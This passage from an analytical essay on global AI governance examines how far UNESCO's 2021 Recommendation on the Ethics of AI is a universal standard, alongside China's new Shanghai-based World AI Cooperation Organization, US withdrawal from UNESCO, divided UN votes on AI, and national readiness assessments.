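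On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, making their countries founding members. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai and names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, bringing the total to at least 37. Few or no Western countries have signed. Twelve countries from Asia, ten from Africa and six from Europe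 and Latin America account for 28 of the original 29.

The new organisation's field overlaps with UNESCO's. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance on AI, and the conference that followed the signing produced an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the agreement mentions the UN Charter and development that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but not human rights, which the Recommendation refers to throughout. The full agreement may differ from the summary.

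In August 2025 Cottiero and Haggard wrote that China's multilateral work on AI took place largely inside UN bodies such as UNESCO, which they called "testbeds" for its future proposals. China can now also take those proposals to the organisation it founded and hosts in Shanghai. It remains interested in UNESCO, as the Codemao project shows, and UNESCO has 194 members and a text that nearly all of them adopted, which the Shanghai organisation cannot yet match. But so broad a membership is also more likely to reject a government's unpopular amendments. In 2021 the majority turned down most of what Russia and Iran asked for, and China is less likely to be refused in this way in Shanghai.

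## How far the Recommendation is a universal standard

Some supporters of the Recommendation call it universal. IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia that works under UNESCO's auspices, describes it in *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* as the "first universally recognized framework for AI ethics". In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) more cautiously call it the first "widely adopted" global standard. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for AI rules grounded in human rights.

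The Recommendation is universal in the sense that no state opposed it, and nearly universal in the sense that it covers almost every state. There is much less evidence that states apply it.

### Adopted without dissent

The Recommendation is universal in the sense that no member state blocked it in 2021. Later descriptions sometimes overstate this. UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) treats the "unanimous endorsement" as a sign of "a worldwide commitment to responsible AI development", although Russia, one of the endorsing states, had already put on record that it might have trouble complying.

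The United States had no vote, but it probably would have joined the consensus. The Biden administration, in office at the time, led a March 2024 resolution in the UN General Assembly on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that also stressed human rights. According to eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, the Assembly adopted it without a vote and more than 120 other states backed it. China was among them. That July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which also passed without a vote. Both texts were non-binding and did not cover military AI. As late as mid-2024, then, the two powers could agree on general principles for AI as long as the principles were not enforceable.

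American policy changed under Trump. On 23 July 2025, the day after giving notice that the United States would leave UNESCO, the administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan said that too many international efforts on AI, at the UN and elsewhere, promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It called for American diplomats to use their position in international bodies to argue for a different approach, which will be hard to do at UNESCO once the United States has left.

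The United States began to vote against AI texts at the UN. It opposed a resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In February 2026 it also voted against a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, AP (2026) reported. The panel assesses AI's risks and its economic and social effects but makes no rules.

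In late November 2026 the opposition was much broader. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development, and it also covers support for the scientific panel and for the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July.

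EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, lists Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay among the draft's opponents. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks there had begun. The United Kingdom said the vote showed there was no consensus. Mexico voted in favour but wanted the UN to respect the mandates it had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because no money had been secured to help poorer countries take part in the second dialogue. EconoTimes does not report China's vote.

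Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, explained the result differently. He said the supporters were states that wanted to build their digital future without the dictates of certain countries and corporations, according to the Russian state news site Vesti (Aleshin, 2026). That may describe some of the 79. But many opponents objected to the procedure, and Canada said that its objections and those of Australia and New Zealand were mainly procedural. So the vote is good evidence that governments disagree about how the UN should handle AI, but only weak evidence that they no longer agree on ethical principles.

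Consensus had also become rare on other subjects. The committee needed a recorded vote on 12 of the 13 texts it approved, and the United States refused to support one on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings in Tehran. With the current American administration voting, a text like the Recommendation would probably not pass by acclamation.

### From 193 members to 194, and then 192

Before the United States returned, UNESCO said that all 193 member states had adopted the Recommendation. Afterwards its website called the text "applicable" to all 194. Both statements are correct, because UNESCO had 193 members in 2021 and now asks 194 to apply the text. But a reader could easily miss the change in wording and conclude that the United States had adopted the Recommendation. Reports that look back at the adoption, such as UNDP's on Bangladesh, still use 193.

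In 2021 UNESCO and the UN each had 193 members, but their memberships differed. The United States, Israel and Liechtenstein were in the UN but not UNESCO. UNESCO's members included Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue, which were not UN members.

A state that joins UNESCO does not sign or ratify recommendations adopted before it joined. The United States therefore never had to decide whether it accepted the AI Recommendation.

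A state that leaves UNESCO no longer has to report to it and loses its right to vote, but UNESCO's constitution keeps the state liable for its debts. American companies that sell abroad will still have to follow any national law that draws on the Recommendation.

Nicaragua will leave on the same day as the United States. It gave notice in May 2025, after UNESCO awarded a press freedom prize to the Nicaraguan newspaper *La Prensa*. Any state that gave notice in 2026 will remain a member until the end of 2027. So UNESCO should have 192 members on 1 January 2027, unless one of the two reverses its decision or another state joins before then.

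UNESCO would then include 189 of the UN's 193 members, or 98%, all except Israel, Liechtenstein, Nicaragua and the United States. This is close to universal by number of countries, but for a standard on AI, the absence of the United States, where OpenAI and Google are based, matters far more than the absence of Liechtenstein.

### How many countries apply it

The reports that member states owe UNESCO would be the most direct evidence of what they have done. In UNESCO (2025), a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, the agency instead cites its readiness assessment, which it says is under way in more than 70 countries, a little over a third of the membership.

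In an assessment, a government answers questions about its laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technical infrastructure. The country also consults AI experts and other interested groups, and UNESCO then recommends policies. One of the first questions in UNESCO's questionnaire is whether the government has any plans to implement the Recommendation, so a country can take part before it has made such plans.

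The figure of 70 includes unfinished assessments. India, Bangladesh, Cambodia and El Salvador have published reports. India's followed consultations with more than 600 people and organisations, and the country presented the results at the AI Impact Summit it hosted in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI*. There is no sign that the United States or China has completed an assessment. UNESCO's submission gives a total but no full list, so it does not show whether either has started one.

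The results UNESCO describes are mostly about what countries lack. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had an internet connection, compared with 44% in cities. Indonesia spent only 0.2% of its national income on research and development. In Senegal, farming and environmental tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked poorly in the countryside and in local languages. Chile's ministries did not coordinate well enough to share data securely. A government needs to know this before it can write sensible rules, and the Senegalese example is an ethical problem as well as a technical one. But none of these results shows whether a government follows the Recommendation, for example by keeping AI out of mass surveillance.

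Outside donors pay for most of the assessment work. The Patrick McGovern Foundation, an American charity, has funded assessments in up to 15 countries, the Japanese government in up to 24 and the European Commission in up to 18. If no country is counted twice, the three have funded assessments in up to 57 of the 70 or so countries. The American government is not one of these donors, so its exit need not stop the assessments, though they could suffer if UNESCO has to cut the staff who run them.

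Many civil society organisations have also lost funding since Trump closed the US Agency for International Development, according to Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa. The Star reported her remarks, made at UNESCO's forum on AI ethics in Bangkok in June 2025, in *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens*.

The Global Index on Responsible AI, produced by Adams's centre, gives a better idea of what governments do. EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* summarises the latest edition, in which countries scored about 35 out of 100 on average. Where a country had a framework in force on some aspect of responsible AI, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South. The index covers national frameworks of every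 origin, so these figures do not measure compliance with the Recommendation. They do suggest that adopting principles is a poor guide to what a government does next, even when it has written them into its own policy.

Yi Zeng, the Chinese researcher whose principles early drafts of the Recommendation had cited, made a similar point in Bangkok. He said that countries could easily agree on terms such as transparency, but that turning them into practical measures was much harder. Singapore's position supports him, since it accepted the text's call for transparency but objected to the sentence on sharing code and datasets.

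The United States and China were both UNESCO members at the time, but neither sent a government delegation to Bangkok. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek were also absent. The 35 ministers who attended came mainly from Asia-Pacific, Africa and Latin America, and a key aim of the meeting was to discuss the readiness assessment. Missing one conference proves little about either country's policy, but it fits the other evidence that the states working most closely with UNESCO on the text are mostly not the ones that build the leading AI systems.

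### A reference text without Washington

The best defence of the Recommendation is that it gives governments a common starting point for their own laws, whether or not Washington takes part. A ministry with few AI specialists can begin from principles and policy areas that its neighbours also use. Cambodia, for example, was working on a data protection law, a cybersecurity law and AI ethics guidelines at the time of its assessment, but had no final national AI strategy, according to OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that El Salvador carried out its assessment with its new national AI agency and now uses the report in its plans for AI.

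Hickok and colleagues add that the Recommendation helped lay the foundation for the UN's later work on AI, including the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. UNESCO also uses it to examine companies. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* describes a study in which 31% of companies claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage. A company can use the same project to compare its practices with the Recommendation, even if its home country is not a UNESCO member.

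There is some evidence that national policy is changing. Between the first and latest editions of the Global Index on Responsible AI, the number of topics covered by the average country's frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. The Recommendation may have contributed, since many assessments took place in the Global South in these years. But governments were also reacting to the spread of chatbots and could borrow from the European Union's AI Act, so it is hard to say how much of the rise is due to UNESCO.

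A critic can reply that UNESCO reached consensus by making the wording voluntary. Russia accepted the text after the drafters added "on a voluntary basis", and China accepted a clause against social scoring and mass surveillance that nobody can enforce. If a state can adopt a standard and carry on as before, we learn little from its adoption, and not much more from 193 such adoptions.

This objection is right about the number, but it does not show that the text is useless. A voluntary standard can gain force when a parliament turns part of it into law. But this would work almost as well if only 60 states had adopted the Recommendation, which weakens the defence. Cambodia needs a good model, and having fewer signatories would not make the model worse.

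Wide adoption has one practical benefit. A campaigner in China or Russia may have little chance of winning, but she can point out that her own government accepted the sentence on surveillance, so the government cannot dismiss it as a foreign standard. An American campaigner cannot make this argument, because no American government ever adopted the text.

### El-Enany's "moderator"

Khaled el-Enany, who succeeded Azoulay in November 2025, still calls the Recommendation the first global standard on AI ethics, as she did. He says that countries are increasingly turning its principles into "concrete policies, strategies, and institutions", and that no country acting alone can make governance keep pace with AI, according to Ajel News' *UNESCO chief praises Saudi partnership, welcomes efforts on ethical AI* (2026). His claim that countries are acting on the principles is plausible, given the growth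 in national frameworks, but it doesn't address how well those policies work.

He has also proposed a broader role for the agency. In September 2026 he told AFP that UNESCO was "uniquely positioned" to become "a true moderator in this global debate" on the risks of AI, as Arab News' *UNESCO can be 'moderator' in AI debate* (2026) reported. This is a more modest ambition than setting a universal standard, since a moderator does not need the participants to agree. They do have to take part, however, and the United States is about to leave UNESCO. UNESCO also now competes as a host with the UN's own dialogue on AI governance and China's organisation in Shanghai.

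The agency's latest forum on AI ethics, in Riyadh that month, was largely about applying the Recommendation. Its agenda included a review of what states had done since 2021 and the institutional, financial and technical obstacles they had met, according to Ajel News' *Global focus on UNESCO AI ethics forum set for Riyadh in 2026* (2026). El-Enany's deputy, Asa Regner, said at the opening that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reported that the Saudi host, Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, wanted countries to start from common principles but adapt their policies to national priorities and cultural contexts. Some adaptation is unavoidable, because Kenya and Japan need different AI policies. But a government could also cite its cultural context to excuse a practice that the Recommendation advises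 against.

UNESCO has also begun to work with smaller groups of willing states. On 8 September, ministers from 25 member states, including Brazil, Egypt, Honduras and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on AI in education, according to Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026). They promised to promote AI in schools but also to monitor it to protect children's cognitive development and teachers' rights. The declaration is narrower in subject than the Recommendation, and its signatories are about an eighth of UNESCO's members.
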